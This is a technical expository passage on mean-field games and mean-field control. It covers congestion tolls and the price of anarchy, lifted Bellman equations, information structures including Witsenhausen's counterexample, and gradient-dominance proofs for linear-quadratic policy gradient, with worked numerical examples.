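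The usual measure of the gap is the price of anarchy, which researchers first used for routing problems like this one. *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (2018) defines it for mean-field games as the average cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the cost of the optimum. It is 4/3 for the two roads, but it can be much larger. If the shortcut costs m¹⁰ instead of m, its cost stays near zero until almost all drivers take it. Selfish drivers still all take it, at a cost of 1 each, while the optimum costs about 0.28 on average, so the ratio is about 3.5. There is no gap if the two roads are equally good and equally prone to congestion, because drivers then split evenly on their own. For a class of linear-quadratic games, the same paper gives an exact condition for the ratio to equal 1.

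### The cost that a selfish agent leaves out

The toll of 1/2 has a general explanation. Suppose that the cost of a step depends on an agent's state and on the distribution, so that the population's average cost is the sum of μ(x) c(x, μ) over all states x. Adding a small share of agents to state y raises this total at the rate

c(y, μ) + Σ over x of μ(x) ∂c(x, μ)/∂μ(y)

The term c(y, μ) is the agent's own cost in state y. The sum is the cost its presence adds for everyone else, which a selfish agent ignores. One agent among N raises each other agent's cost only by an amount of order 1/N, but the total over all of them does not vanish as the population grows. An extra driver on the shortcut raises the cost of each of the mN drivers there by 1/N, which adds up to m. At the optimum m is 1/2, the same as the toll.

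Carmona and colleagues prove a dynamic version in continuous time. Each agent chooses its velocity and incurs a cost for effort and another that depends on its position and on the distribution of the population. The conditions for the equilibrium and the optimum differ only in one kind of term, the effect of an agent's position on the costs of all the others. If every agent pays a charge equal to this effect, the equilibrium of the modified game is the optimum of the original control problem. The proof requires smooth costs and a unique solution to the planner's conditions, which convexity guarantees. To set the charge, a regulator must know how costs depend on the distribution, which a regulator who is still learning the system may not know.

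Even a partial charge lowers the average cost. If drivers pay a fraction λ of the delay they cause, they compare m + λm with 1, and the share on the shortcut is 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1/2, the share is 2/3 and the average cost before tolls is 7/9, so half the charge achieves eight-ninths of the possible saving. Carmona and colleagues suggest raising λ from 0 to 1 in stages. For costs that are convex in the distances between agents, they prove that the equilibrium moves continuously with λ, so gradual changes in the charge do not cause jumps in behaviour.

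Selfish agents sometimes unintentionally minimise a common function, called a potential. *Connections between Mean-Field Game and Social Welfare Optimization* (2017) notes that equilibria are generally inefficient in non-cooperative games that lack a potential. However, having one does not guarantee efficiency. The two-road game has the potential (1 − m) + m²/2, which is lowest at m = 1. With a toll equal to m, the potential becomes 1 − m + m², which is the average cost.

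### The distribution as the state

An agent in a mean-field game can find its best response by dynamic programming when the path of the population distribution is fixed. The mean-field control problem needs a different formulation because changing the policy changes that path.

Carmona and Laurière treat the planner as the only decision-maker, in what they call a lifted Markov decision process:

- The state is the distribution μ.
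- The action is a joint distribution ā, where ā(x, u) is the share of all agents that are in state x and take action u. For each x, these shares must add up to μ(x), because the planner cannot change where the agents are now.
- The cost of a step is the sum of ā(x, u) c(x, u, μ) over all states and actions.
- The next state is the distribution μ′(y) = Σ over x and u of ā(x, u) P(y | x, u, μ).

Suppose that 20% of the computers in a network are infected and undefended, and the planner wants a quarter of these to switch on their defences. If x is this state, then ā(x, u) is 0.05 when u is "switch" and 0.15 when u is "do nothing". Each computer in this state can carry out the plan by switching with probability ā(x, switch)/μ(x) = 0.05/0.20 = 1/4.

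The lowest achievable cost from each distribution satisfies the Bellman equation

V(μ) = min over ā of { Σ over x and u of ā(x, u) c(x, u, μ) + γ E[V(μ′)] }

The expectation is over the common noise, without which μ′ is certain. Carmona and Laurière prove, under boundedness and continuity conditions, that the equation has a unique solution and that repeatedly applying its right-hand side converges to it. They also prove that some optimal plan depends only on the current distribution, and that the planner does not need to randomise between plans. The individual agents may still have to randomise. On the two roads, the planner can choose the plan "half on each" without randomising, and each driver then tosses a coin to pick a road.

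The same approach can fail if the table covers only the representative agent's own states and actions. When half of the drivers use the shortcut, a single driver's table contains 1 for the ring road and 1/2 for the shortcut. Choosing the lowest entry is right for one driver, but if all drivers do so, they all take the shortcut and its entry rises to 1. The minimum in the Q-learning update compares one agent's actions while everyone else's behavior is held fixed. In the control problem, changing the action in state x changes it for every agent in that state, which alters the next population distribution.

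To solve this, the table has to evaluate rules for the whole population. In the two-road example, it would have an entry 1 − m + m² for each split m, and the lowest entry would be the correct one. Adding the distribution to the single agent's table is not enough if the agent still picks the lowest entry for its own state.

*Dynamic Programming Principles for Mean-Field Controls with Learning* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows the failure by running ordinary Q-learning on a small control problem. Each agent is in state 0 or state 1 and can stay or try to move. An attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.5 from state 0 and 0.8 from state 1. State 1 gives a higher reward, but everyone's reward falls as state 1 fills up and as the population moves away from a target distribution.

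After 10,000 updates, the estimated value of staying in state 0 was −4.41 when 1% of the population had started there and −4.87 when 99% had. In state 1, staying had a higher estimated value than moving in the first run (−3.24 against −3.58), but both actions had a value of −3.78 in the second. The runs may not have fully converged, but the table would be inadequate even if they had, because rewards depend on the population distribution and the table has no entry for it.

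Gu and colleagues replace it with a function Q(μ, h), where h gives the probability of each action in each state. This is the lifted formulation again, with ā(x, u) = μ(x) h(u | x). They prove that this function satisfies a Bellman equation. If the agents do not influence each other, Q(μ, h) is the ordinary Q-function averaged over the population. *Continuous-time q-learning for mean-field control problems* (2023) gives a corresponding equation for problems with an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by rewarding randomness in the policy.

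The lifted state is continuous even if each agent has only a few states. For example, a distribution over four states is a point in a three-dimensional set. An exact table would need infinitely many entries, so learning algorithms have to round or approximate.

### What the solutions give a finite population

In a game with N players, the mean-field equilibrium policy is generally only an ε-Nash equilibrium, where ε goes to zero as N grows if the mean-field approximation is accurate. Laurière and colleagues note that this result holds even if the N-player game has no exact equilibrium. It is generally easier to prove than the converse, that exact equilibria of the N-player games converge to the mean-field equilibrium as N grows.

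The approximate equilibrium is also simpler to use than an exact one because, without common noise, the mean-field policy depends only on the player's own state and the time.

For mean-field control, the corresponding result is that the mean-field optimal policy is nearly optimal for N agents. Suppose that, for every policy under consideration, the average cost with N agents is within δ of its mean-field value. With N agents, the mean-field optimal policy's average cost is then at most δ above its mean-field value, and any other policy's is at most δ below its own, so no other policy can have an average cost more than 2δ lower.

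The two roads illustrate the difference between these guarantees, because a larger population brings the coin toss closer to optimal but no closer to an equilibrium. If N drivers toss coins, the share on the shortcut varies a little from day to day, which raises the expected average cost to 3/4 + 1/(4N). For 100 drivers this is 0.7525, compared with 0.75 if a dispatcher sends exactly 50 each way. But a driver who always takes the shortcut while the other 99 toss coins has an expected cost of 0.505. The gain from defecting is 0.2475, and it approaches 1/4 as the population grows.

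### Large coalitions that compete

Many populations are partly cooperative and partly selfish. Two ride-hailing companies, for example, may each coordinate thousands of cars while competing with each other. Shao, Shen and Laurière (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games*, model such populations as a game between a fixed number of coalitions. Each coalition has a central player, who chooses a single policy for all its members and tries to maximise their average reward. The policy may depend on an agent's own state and on the state distributions of all the coalitions. A mean-field type game is this model with infinitely many agents in every coalition, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium between the central players.

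Each central player solves a control problem that accounts for the effect of its policy on the distributions. The model therefore differs from a mean-field game with several types of agent, in which lorries and cars may follow different rules but every driver still decides alone.

Suppose K companies of equal size control all the drivers in the two-road example. An extra car on the shortcut causes a total delay of m, of which 1/K falls on the company's own cars. The company therefore compares m + m/K with 1, as if it were paying a fraction 1/K of the full charge. The resulting share on the shortcut is K/(K + 1).

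| Number of companies | Share on the shortcut | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

One company gives the mean-field control solution, and a very large number of small ones comes close to the mean-field game.

Shao and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the mean-field type game is an approximate equilibrium between finite coalitions. The smallest coalition affects the approximation most, because its distribution is the least predictable. The theorem requires γ(1 + L_π + L_p) < 1, where L_π and L_p measure how strongly policies and transition probabilities respond to the distributions. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, L_π + L_p must be less than about 0.11, so the theorem covers only weak interactions unless the coalitions discount the future heavily.

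### Who can commit the agents

The choice between these models depends partly on who can make agents follow a policy. Mean-field control assumes a planner can bind every agent to a policy, a mean-field type game assumes each coalition can bind its own members, and a mean-field game assumes nobody can bind anyone else. A common goal does not justify using mean-field control if agents can still gain by defecting.

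Advice can sometimes replace commitment. Laurière and colleagues describe correlated equilibria, in which a central body recommends a policy to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. In the messaging-app example, the body can recommend the same app to everyone. People then have good reason to follow the advice, and the population avoids the inefficient even split. Advice does not help in the two-road example. If a navigation service sends a driver to the ring road, that driver does better on the shortcut unless it is completely full, so the only correlated equilibrium has everyone on the shortcut.

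A company that programs its own delivery vehicles does not have this problem, because it can program them to toss the coin. It should therefore solve the control problem. If it instead trains each vehicle to minimise its own travel time, the fleet can end up at the selfish equilibrium and spend a third more time travelling than necessary. A city with human drivers can compute the same optimum, but it needs a toll or an enforceable rule to achieve it.

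## What each agent observes in a large population

The information structure specifies what each agent knows when it acts. If Iᵢ stands for everything agent i has observed and still remembers, its policy is a function of that information, uᵢ = gᵢ(Iᵢ). For example, a company can program its vehicles to follow any policy that uses only what each vehicle knows. A vehicle that cannot see the traffic cannot follow the rule "take the shortcut if less than half of the fleet is on it".

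### From the full state to a noisy reading

The table lists common information structures, roughly from the most to the least shared.

| Information structure | What an agent knows | Example for a delivery fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | The states of all agents | The position of every vehicle |
| Mean-field sharing | Its own state and the mean field of every type | Its own position and the traffic of vans and lorries |
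| Partial mean-field sharing | Its own state and the mean field of some types | Its own position and the traffic of vans |
| Delayed sharing | Its own state and the states of all agents some steps ago | Its own position and a ten-minute-old map of the fleet |
| Own state only | Its own state | Its own position |
| Noisy own observation | A reading that contains errors | A poor satellite fix |

In every structure except the first, agents know different things, so information is distributed. The order is approximate because an old map of every vehicle can be more or less useful than current averages. Memory also matters. Arabneydi and Mahajan, who analyse both forms of mean-field sharing, assume perfect recall, meaning that agents remember everything they have observed.

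### When linear policies stop being optimal

Control theorists also classify information structures by what agents know about each other's information:

- In a classical structure, each decision-maker knows everything that earlier decision-makers observed and did.
- In a partially nested structure, each one knows what was observed and done by those whose actions affect its own observations.
- All other structures are non-classical.

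In a convoy where each lorry reacts only to the lorries ahead, the information structure is partially nested if every driver knows what all the drivers ahead have seen and done. It is non-classical if each driver sees only the gap to the lorry in front, because that gap depends on decisions the driver in front made using information that the driver behind does not have.

Ho and Chu proved that linear policies are optimal for linear-quadratic problems with Gaussian noise and partially nested information. Hans Witsenhausen had shown in 1968 that linear policies can be suboptimal under non-classical information, even with two controllers who each act once.

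In Witsenhausen's counterexample, the initial state x₀ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller observes x₀ exactly and moves the state to x₁ = x₀ + u₁, at a cost of k²u₁². The second controller observes x₁ plus noise of variance 1 and chooses u₂ at no cost. The remaining cost is (x₁ − u₂)², so the second controller must estimate x₁.

Take σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If the first controller uses a linear rule x₁ = αx₀, the best guess is linear as well, and the expected total cost is

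(1 − α)² + 25α² / (1 + 25α²)

The minimum is 0.96, barely below the 0.9615 that results if the first controller does nothing. If the first controller instead moves every positive state to +5 and every negative state to −5, the second controller only has to tell +5 from −5, and noise of variance 1 almost never causes a mistake. The moves add about 0.40 to the objective, and the guessing error adds close to zero.

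A numerical search over piecewise linear rules found a still better compromise, which *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) lists with the others:

| First controller's rule | Cost of moving | Cost of guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Move to +5 or −5 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Best rule from the numerical search | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

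The first controller's action both changes the state and acts as a signal, and a linear rule uses that signal poorly. According to *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010), Mitter and Sahai showed that, for some parameters, rounding rules of this kind beat the best linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor. If the second controller also observed x₀, the first would not need to signal. It could do nothing, the second could choose u₂ = x₀, and the total cost would be zero.

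Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, determined when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, they are optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k is above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, so k = 0.2 and k = 1 are both far below it, and non-linear rules do better. The 2025 paper had treated k = 1 as a case with a linear optimum, and its numerical method returned a linear rule there, presumably because the benefit of a non-linear rule is too small for the method to detect.

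Below the threshold, the optimal rule is also hard to write down. Lu and Li prove that for large x₀ it lies outside a broad class of functions that includes polynomials, exponentials and staircases with finitely many steps. Neural networks of fixed size with the usual activation functions belong to this class, so they can approximate the optimal rule but not represent it exactly.

In a large population with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, if only the costs link the agents and each agent's state evolves separately, then own-state information is partially nested, and linear policies are optimal when the noise is Gaussian. If the agents' states influence each other, both own-state information and mean-field sharing are generally non-classical.

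Arabneydi and Mahajan prove that the linear policies described earlier are nevertheless optimal under mean-field sharing, even when the noise is not Gaussian. A controller that observed the whole system would base each agent's action only on that agent's state and the averages. Agents that know these quantities can choose the same actions, so they gain nothing by signalling.

### A coordinator that sees only what everyone knows

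For cooperative problems outside this special case, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed the common-information method, whose history the tutorial *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) describes. The method turns a problem with many decision-makers into one with a single, fictitious decision-maker:

1. Split each agent's information into a common part, which all agents know, and a private part.
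2. Imagine a coordinator that observes only the common part.
3. Let the coordinator choose a prescription for each agent, which is a map from the agent's private information to an action.
4. Have each agent apply its prescription to its private information.

The coordinator doesn't have to exist, because every agent knows the common information and the coordinator's strategy and can work out the prescriptions alone. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) shows that the coordinator's problem is equivalent to the original one.

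Suppose two devices share a radio channel, and a transmission fails if both send at once. Each device knows whether it has a message waiting, and both hear what happens on the channel. The coordinator might prescribe "send if you have a message" to the first device and "stay silent" to the second. If the channel then stays quiet, both devices know that the first had no message, and the coordinator can give the next turn to the second.

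The coordinator keeps track of a belief b, the probability distribution of the system's state and everyone's private information given the common information and past prescriptions. If Γ is the list of prescriptions, the lowest achievable cost satisfies

V(b) = min over Γ of { expected cost of Γ under b + γ E[V(b′)] }

The lifted problem in mean-field control has the same form, with one prescription that all agents share.

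The method applies if neither an agent's private information nor the newly shared information grows without limit. *Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized Stochastic Control Systems with Partial History Sharing* (Arabneydi and Mahajan, 2020) lists delayed, periodic and mean-field sharing as examples. The method also covers agents that share nothing, but the coordinator then observes nothing and has to fix all its prescriptions in advance.

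The main difficulty is the number of prescriptions. An agent with 10 possible private states and 2 actions has 2^10 = 1,024 possible prescriptions, and 100 such agents have 2^1000 combinations. Giving all agents the same prescription reduces the number of choices to 1,024, but the best common prescription may be worse than the best combination of different ones.

Sharing information is even more valuable when the agents do not know the dynamics. *Regret Bounds for Decentralized Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Dynamical Systems* (Asghari, Ouyang and Nayyar, 2020) studies two agents who each control a separate linear system and share a quadratic cost. Regret is the total cost over T steps in excess of what agents who knew the dynamics would incur. If both systems are unknown and the agents do not communicate, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, so the average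 excess cost per step need not vanish. Each agent needs to predict the other's system to coordinate, but its own data contain no information about that system.

If only one system is unknown and its agent reports its state to the other agent, regret of order √T over T steps is possible, up to logarithmic factors. The average excess cost per step then falls to about a tenth when the number of steps grows 100-fold. The algorithm of Asghari and colleagues acts like a fictitious coordinator by having each agent run the same single-agent learner on the shared data, which keeps the agents' plans consistent.

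### When agents can predict the mean field

In a very large population without common noise, much of this sharing is unnecessary, because any agent that knows the model, the common policy and the starting distribution can compute the path of the mean field in advance. Wibault, Forkel and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games*, note that policies need the mean field as an input only if there is common noise. Otherwise the agent's own state and the time are enough.

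In a finite population the prediction is slightly wrong. Arabneydi and Mahajan calculate the resulting loss in performance for linear-quadratic problems with partial mean-field sharing. Their agents use the same policy as under mean-field sharing, but replace each unobserved average with a prediction that starts at the expected initial average and then follows the model without noise. Over T steps, the loss is of order T/n, where n is the size of the smallest type whose average the agents do not observe. It shrinks as 1/n because it depends on the square of the prediction error, which is of order 1/√n.

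The result assumes that the noise is independent across agents and that the dynamics and costs do not change with the size of the population. Over a long run, it is also important that errors in the prediction do not grow. Suppose that each agent's state evolves as

xᵢ′ = 0.5xᵢ + 0.9x̄ + uᵢ + wᵢ

and that squared states and squared actions are equally costly. Under mean-field sharing, the optimal policy corrects an agent's deviation from the average with a gain of about 0.27 and uses a separate gain for the average. If the agents predict an average of zero, they apply the gain of 0.27 to their whole state. Any actual average is then multiplied by 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.27 = 1.13 at every step.

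Adding agents makes the first error smaller but does not stop it from growing. A gain above 0.4 would stop the growth, but agents would then correct their individual deviations more strongly than is worthwhile. It is therefore safe to assume that own-state policies lose little over a short horizon, or when the average is stable without any agent observing it.

### Inferring the mean field under common noise

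Common noise rules out such predictions, although agents that observe the common shocks can still track the mean field as it changes. Agents that observe neither the shocks nor the mean field must infer it from other evidence, such as their own state.

Suppose that common noise gives the population average x̄ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Agent i's state is xᵢ = x̄ + dᵢ, where the deviation dᵢ is independent of the average and has a mean of 0 and a variance of 3. If both are normally distributed, the agent's best estimate of the average is

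E[x̄ | xᵢ] = (Cov(x̄, xᵢ) / Var(xᵢ)) xᵢ = (1 / (1 + 3)) xᵢ = xᵢ/4

An agent in state 8 therefore estimates that the average is 2 and that its own deviation is 6. Observing its own state reduces the variance of its estimate of the average by only a quarter, from 1 to 0.75, however large the population is.

Observing other agents helps more. If an agent knows n states, including its own, the remaining variance is 3/(n + 3), which is 0.25 for 9 states and 0.01 for 297. Algorithms that estimate the mean field from local contacts rely on this reduction. If the average stays constant while the agent's deviation is redrawn independently at every step, remembering nine of its own past states is as informative as seeing nine agents at once.

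The quality of the estimate also depends on the policy. If all agents correct their deviations more strongly, so that the variance of dᵢ falls from 3 to 1, each agent's state becomes a better guide to the average. The estimate becomes xᵢ/2, and the remaining variance falls to 0.5. A team may therefore benefit from more correction than the deviations alone would justify, much as Witsenhausen's first controller benefits from moving the state to a recognisable value. So taking the best policy under mean-field sharing and replacing the mean field with an estimate is not always optimal.

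Agents often also share a public signal, such as a price or a reported infection rate. In principle, an agent should use its entire history of states, actions and signals, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With 10 states, 3 actions and 5 signals, there are 150 combinations per step and about 6 × 10^21 histories after ten steps. Wibault and colleagues let the policy depend only on the agent's current state and the history of public signals, which is the same for all agents. They assume that the agent's private past adds no further information about the mean field and the common noise. This is plausible for an investor who knows the history of prices, but it does not hold in every model.

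One experiment tested the value of memory in a game about a beach bar that may close halfway through an episode. Agents want to be near the bar while it is open and away from it when it closes, but they see only the average position of the crowd, not the time or whether the bar has closed. Only agents with memory learned to move away just before the possible closing time.

In a second game, about saving and spending, agents observed interest rates and wages. These prices gave agents so much information that a policy without memory had about the same exploitability as one with memory, but only the agents with memory learned to spend their wealth near the end of the episode. The method has no proof of convergence to an equilibrium, although training was stable in all the experiments.

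### Noisy views of one hidden state

In *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations*, Bayraktar and Kara (2026) analyse cooperative problems in which all agents depend on a single state that none of them can observe directly. Each agent receives its own noisy reading of the hidden state and remembers its past readings and actions. The agents influence the next hidden state only through the distribution of their actions. Random shocks to the hidden state affect everyone, so the problem stays random even with infinitely many agents.

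The population's response to the hidden state becomes predictable, even though no single agent knows the state for certain. Suppose a power grid is either overloaded or not, and each appliance detects this correctly with probability 0.8. If every appliance switches off when it detects an overload, 80% switch off during an overload and 20% at other times.

The agents may have to randomise. Suppose that the operator wants half of the appliances to switch off whether or not the grid is overloaded. If all appliances follow the same deterministic rule based on the current reading, the share that switches off can be only 0%, 20%, 80% or 100%. If each appliance tosses a fair coin instead, the share is 50%. The operator could get the same share by telling half of the appliances to switch off and the other half to stay on. Bayraktar and Kara prove that in an infinite population one randomised policy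 can always replace such a mixture of policies.

In a small team, assigning agents different roles can work better than giving them all the same policy. Arabneydi and Mahajan give an example in which two identical agents each choose between two actions and pay a penalty if they choose the same one. With a common policy, they choose the same action at least half of the time, but with assigned roles they never do. Bayraktar and Kara show that this advantage fades in a large population, where the common policy that is optimal for infinitely many agents performs within order 1/√N of the best combination of individual policies for N agents.

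Bayraktar and Kara's theorem covers finite horizons and actions that are numbers from a bounded range. It also requires transition probabilities, costs and the distribution of readings to change smoothly, in the Lipschitz sense. The error bound grows exponentially with the length of the agents' memory. For moderate values of the Lipschitz constants (0.5 for the transitions and 1 for the readings), it roughly doubles with every step, so keeping it constant over ten more steps takes about a million times as many agents. They also give a dynamic programme, but solving it requires searching an infinite-dimensional set of policies, and they leave practical algorithms to future work.

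### Games in which agents forget

Agents with little memory may have to act on their current observation alone. *Partially Observed Mean Field Games Without Perfect Recall* (Zhang, Zhang and Yao, 2026) proves that an equilibrium can still exist then. The proof is difficult because the two conditions for an equilibrium use different information. An agent's best response depends only on the current observation, but the distribution of the population depends on the whole history of observations.

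The proof requires the set of actions to be bounded and convex, the action to enter the dynamics linearly, and the running cost to be strongly convex in the action. It also requires noise that affects every direction of the state and the observation, and policies that change smoothly with time and the observation. The most demanding assumption is that small changes in the observations cause only small changes in the conditional distribution of the population. The theorem concerns an infinite population, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how well an infinite population approximates a finite one.

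In a model of lending between banks, agents with memory had much lower costs than agents without it. A hidden liquidity pressure affects the cost of borrowing, and all banks observe the same noisy signal of it. In 8,000 simulated runs, the average cost was −0.031 with memory and 1.785 without it. (Costs can be negative because borrowing brings a benefit when the pressure is high.) Memory hardly improved the banks' estimates of the pressure, which had a typical error of 1.131 with memory and 1.140 without it. Much of the benefit probably arose because a bank that remembers past signals can also work out the average reserves of all banks and respond to them.

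These figures come from one set of parameters, and memory need not lower costs in every game. A team with a common goal that chooses its policy optimally cannot do worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever does not help. Selfish agents, however, all react to the new information, and the resulting equilibrium can be worse for everyone.

The population can also affect how informative an agent's observations are. In *The microstructure of information through mean field learning interaction* (Souganidis, Xu and Zariphopoulou, 2026), agents try to find out which of two possibilities is true, such as whether a new product is good or bad. They pay for information until they are confident enough to decide, and the quality of that information depends on how many others have already decided and what they chose. For example, early buyers who write detailed reviews make it easier for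 later buyers to judge the product.

Souganidis and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium, and that with N agents, no agent can gain more than order 1/√(N − 1) by deviating from it. As in Witsenhausen's problem, what one agent does affects what others know. But an agent in a mean-field game ignores its own tiny effect on the signal, so it has no reason to write a better review to help later buyers.

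## Gradient dominance when the population average is observed

In a linear-quadratic team whose agents observe their own state and the population average, learning reduces to finding the right gains. Gradient dominance, which lets gradient descent find the best gain for a single controller, also holds for such a team, by the same proof.

### From the inequality to fast convergence

A cost function C has gradient dominance if there is a constant κ such that, for every gain K with finite cost,

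C(K) − C(K*) ≤ κ ‖∇C(K)‖²

Here K* is an optimal gain, and ‖∇C(K)‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. If the gradient is zero, the excess cost on the left is also zero, so gradient descent cannot stop at a suboptimal gain.

The function x² is gradient dominated, with κ = 1/4. The function x⁴ is not, even though its only flat point is its minimum, because its excess over the minimum value divided by its squared gradient is 1/(16x²), which grows without limit near zero. Gradient descent on x⁴ therefore becomes slower and slower near the minimum.

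Dominance ensures that the slope is steep enough, but a step can still overshoot. The second ingredient is smoothness, which means that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two gains. A step of size η then satisfies

C(K − η∇C(K)) ≤ C(K) − η(1 − βη/2) ‖∇C(K)‖²

With η = 1/β, the cost falls by at least ‖∇C(K)‖²/(2β). By dominance, this is at least a fraction 1/(2κβ) of the excess cost, so

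new excess ≤ (1 − 1/(2κβ)) × old excess

If 2κβ = 100, for example, each step removes at least 1% of the excess, and about 460 steps reduce it to a hundredth of its initial value. This is called linear convergence, and it means that the number of steps needed for an accuracy of ε grows only like log(1/ε).

The cost of a regulator goes to infinity at the edge of the stabilising set, so it is not smooth everywhere. Smoothness is needed only on the sublevel set, the set of gains whose cost is no higher than that of the starting gain. A descent step with step size below 2/β cannot leave this set, because the cost would first have to rise, and the inequality above rules that out.

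The square in the dominance inequality affects how fast policy gradient converges. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, describe a weaker version for decision processes with finitely many states and actions. It bounds the excess by the gradient itself instead of its square, and the guaranteed number of steps then grows like 1/ε. They also cite a result that policy gradient always finds the best softmax policy eventually, but in some problems the number of steps is doubly exponential in 1/(1 − γ). Softmax policies turn adjustable scores into action probabilities.

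### A regulator with one gain

Take a regulator with A = B = Q = R = 1, no noise, and a random starting state with mean 0 and variance 1. With u = −kx the state evolves as x′ = (1 − k)x, so the system is stable when 0 < k < 2. The expected total cost is

C(k) = (1 + k²) / (2k − k²)

Its derivative is 2(k² + k − 1) / (2k − k²)², which is zero at k = 0.618, where the cost is 1.618. The table shows gradient descent from k = 1 with a step size of 0.1.

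| Step | k | Gradient | Cost | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.3820 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.955 | 1.708 | 0.0903 |
| 2 | 0.705 | 0.482 | 1.639 | 0.0215 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.224 | 1.622 | 0.0043 |
| 4 | 0.634 | 0.095 | 1.619 | 0.0008 |

Each step removes more than three quarters of the excess.

The same step size fails when the starting gain is k = 0.1, which is close to the edge of the stabilising set. The gradient there is about −49, so the first step moves k to 5.03, where the system is unstable. With a step size of 0.001, the first step moves k to 0.149 and lowers the cost from 5.3 to 3.7. A safe step size therefore depends on the cost of the starting gain.

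### The proof for a single controller

This example is too simple to show why dominance holds, because its cost function happens to be convex. With several states the cost is generally not convex, and Fazel and colleagues prove dominance directly. The proof uses three matrices:

- P_K gives the cost of continuing with K, so that the total cost from state x is xᵀP_K x.
- Σ_K is the expected sum of xxᵀ over all the states visited under K.
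- E_K = (R + BᵀP_K B)K − BᵀP_K A measures how much a one-time change of action could help.

If E_K is zero, no single change of action lowers the cost in any state, and K is optimal. The gradient is

∇C(K) = 2 E_K Σ_K

The proof then has four steps:

1. Follow the path of states under the optimal gain K*. The excess cost of K equals the sum of the savings along this path, where each saving comes from taking the optimal action once and then returning to K.
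2. The saving in state x is a quadratic function of the change in action. Completing the square shows that it is at most xᵀE_Kᵀ(R + BᵀP_K B)⁻¹E_K x.
3. Adding up these bounds shows that the excess cost is at most ‖Σ_K*‖ / σ(R) times ‖E_K‖², where σ(R) is the smallest eigenvalue of R.
4. Because E_K = ½ ∇C(K) Σ_K⁻¹, a small gradient implies a small E_K.

The result is

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ ‖Σ_K*‖ / (4 μ² σ(R)) × ‖∇C(K)‖²

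where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of E[x₀x₀ᵀ], which measures how much the starting state varies in its least variable direction. Fazel and colleagues drop the factor of 4, which makes their constant larger but does not affect the argument. In the one-gain example, the formula gives κ = 0.29, while the smallest constant that works is about 0.10.

The fourth step has two requirements. First, Σ_K must be invertible, so the states must vary in every direction. If one component of the state is always zero, the gain on it doesn't affect the cost, so the gradient with respect to that gain is zero whatever the gain's value. Either a random starting state or noise prevents this.

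Second, the learner must be free to change every entry of K. Suppose there are two state variables and one action, and the action may depend only on the first variable. The second entry of K is then fixed at zero, so the learner can use only the first entry of the gradient. If, for example, E_K = (1, −2) and Σ_K has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, then E_K Σ_K = (0, −3). The first entry of the gradient is zero, so descent stops even though E_K is not zero.

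The first three steps still hold in this case, but the fourth no longer turns them into a bound in terms of the gradient available to the learner. The proof therefore cannot exclude bad stopping points in restricted problems, though it does not show that they exist. Rewriting the regulator as a convex problem explains gradient dominance more generally, but that approach must also handle such restrictions.

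Fazel and colleagues also analyse two faster methods. The natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by Σ_K⁻¹, which a learner can estimate from the states it observes. The Gauss–Newton method replaces K by K − (R + BᵀP_K B)⁻¹E_K. In the example, its first two steps take k from 1 to 0.667 and then to 0.619, where the cost is within 0.000004 of the optimum. But the method requires R + BᵀP_K B, and they left open how to estimate it from samples.

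### Two regulators for a whole population

Carmona, Laurière and Tan (2019), in *Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, extended the proof to cooperative populations. In their model, the state of agent i evolves as

xᵢ′ = Axᵢ + Āx̄ + Buᵢ + B̄ū + w⁰ + wᵢ

where x̄ and ū are the average state and action, w⁰ is common noise and wᵢ is the agent's own noise. The average cost per step penalises deviations from the averages with the matrices Q and R, and the averages themselves with Q + Q̄ and R + R̄. All agents use the policy

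uᵢ = −K(xᵢ − x̄) − Lx̄

The deviations xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero over the population, so the average action is ū = −Lx̄. Averaging the first equation over all agents, and then subtracting the result from it, gives two separate systems:

x̄′ = (A + Ā − (B + B̄)L) x̄ + w⁰

(xᵢ − x̄)′ = (A − BK)(xᵢ − x̄) + wᵢ

These equations are exact for an infinite population. With N agents, the average of their own noises also enters the first equation and drops out of the second.

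The gain K affects only the deviations, and L affects only the average. The cost splits in the same way:

C(K, L) = C_dev(K) + C_avg(L)

Each part is the cost of an ordinary regulator that observes its whole state, so each is gradient dominated. Adding the two inequalities shows that the total cost is also gradient dominated, with the larger of the two constants.

In the earlier example with xᵢ′ = 0.5xᵢ + 0.9x̄ + uᵢ + wᵢ, the deviations form a regulator with A = 0.5, and the average forms one with A = 1.4. The optimal gain is again 0.27 for the deviations and is 0.99 for the average.

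The joint gain of 100 agents with one-dimensional states has 10,000 entries, while the policy above has only two free numbers, K and L. This restriction is harmless if the agents are exchangeable and start with a common policy of this form. The gradient of the full problem is then symmetric across agents, so even unrestricted descent would change only K and L.

The argument does need a common cost. In a game, the agents generally do not descend a single function.

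Gradient dominance also requires both the deviations and the average to vary, either initially or through noise. Common noise helps because it keeps the average moving, which makes the effect of L observable. With a single agent, the deviation is always zero, and in simulations by Carmona and colleagues, a single agent learned L but not K, as expected.

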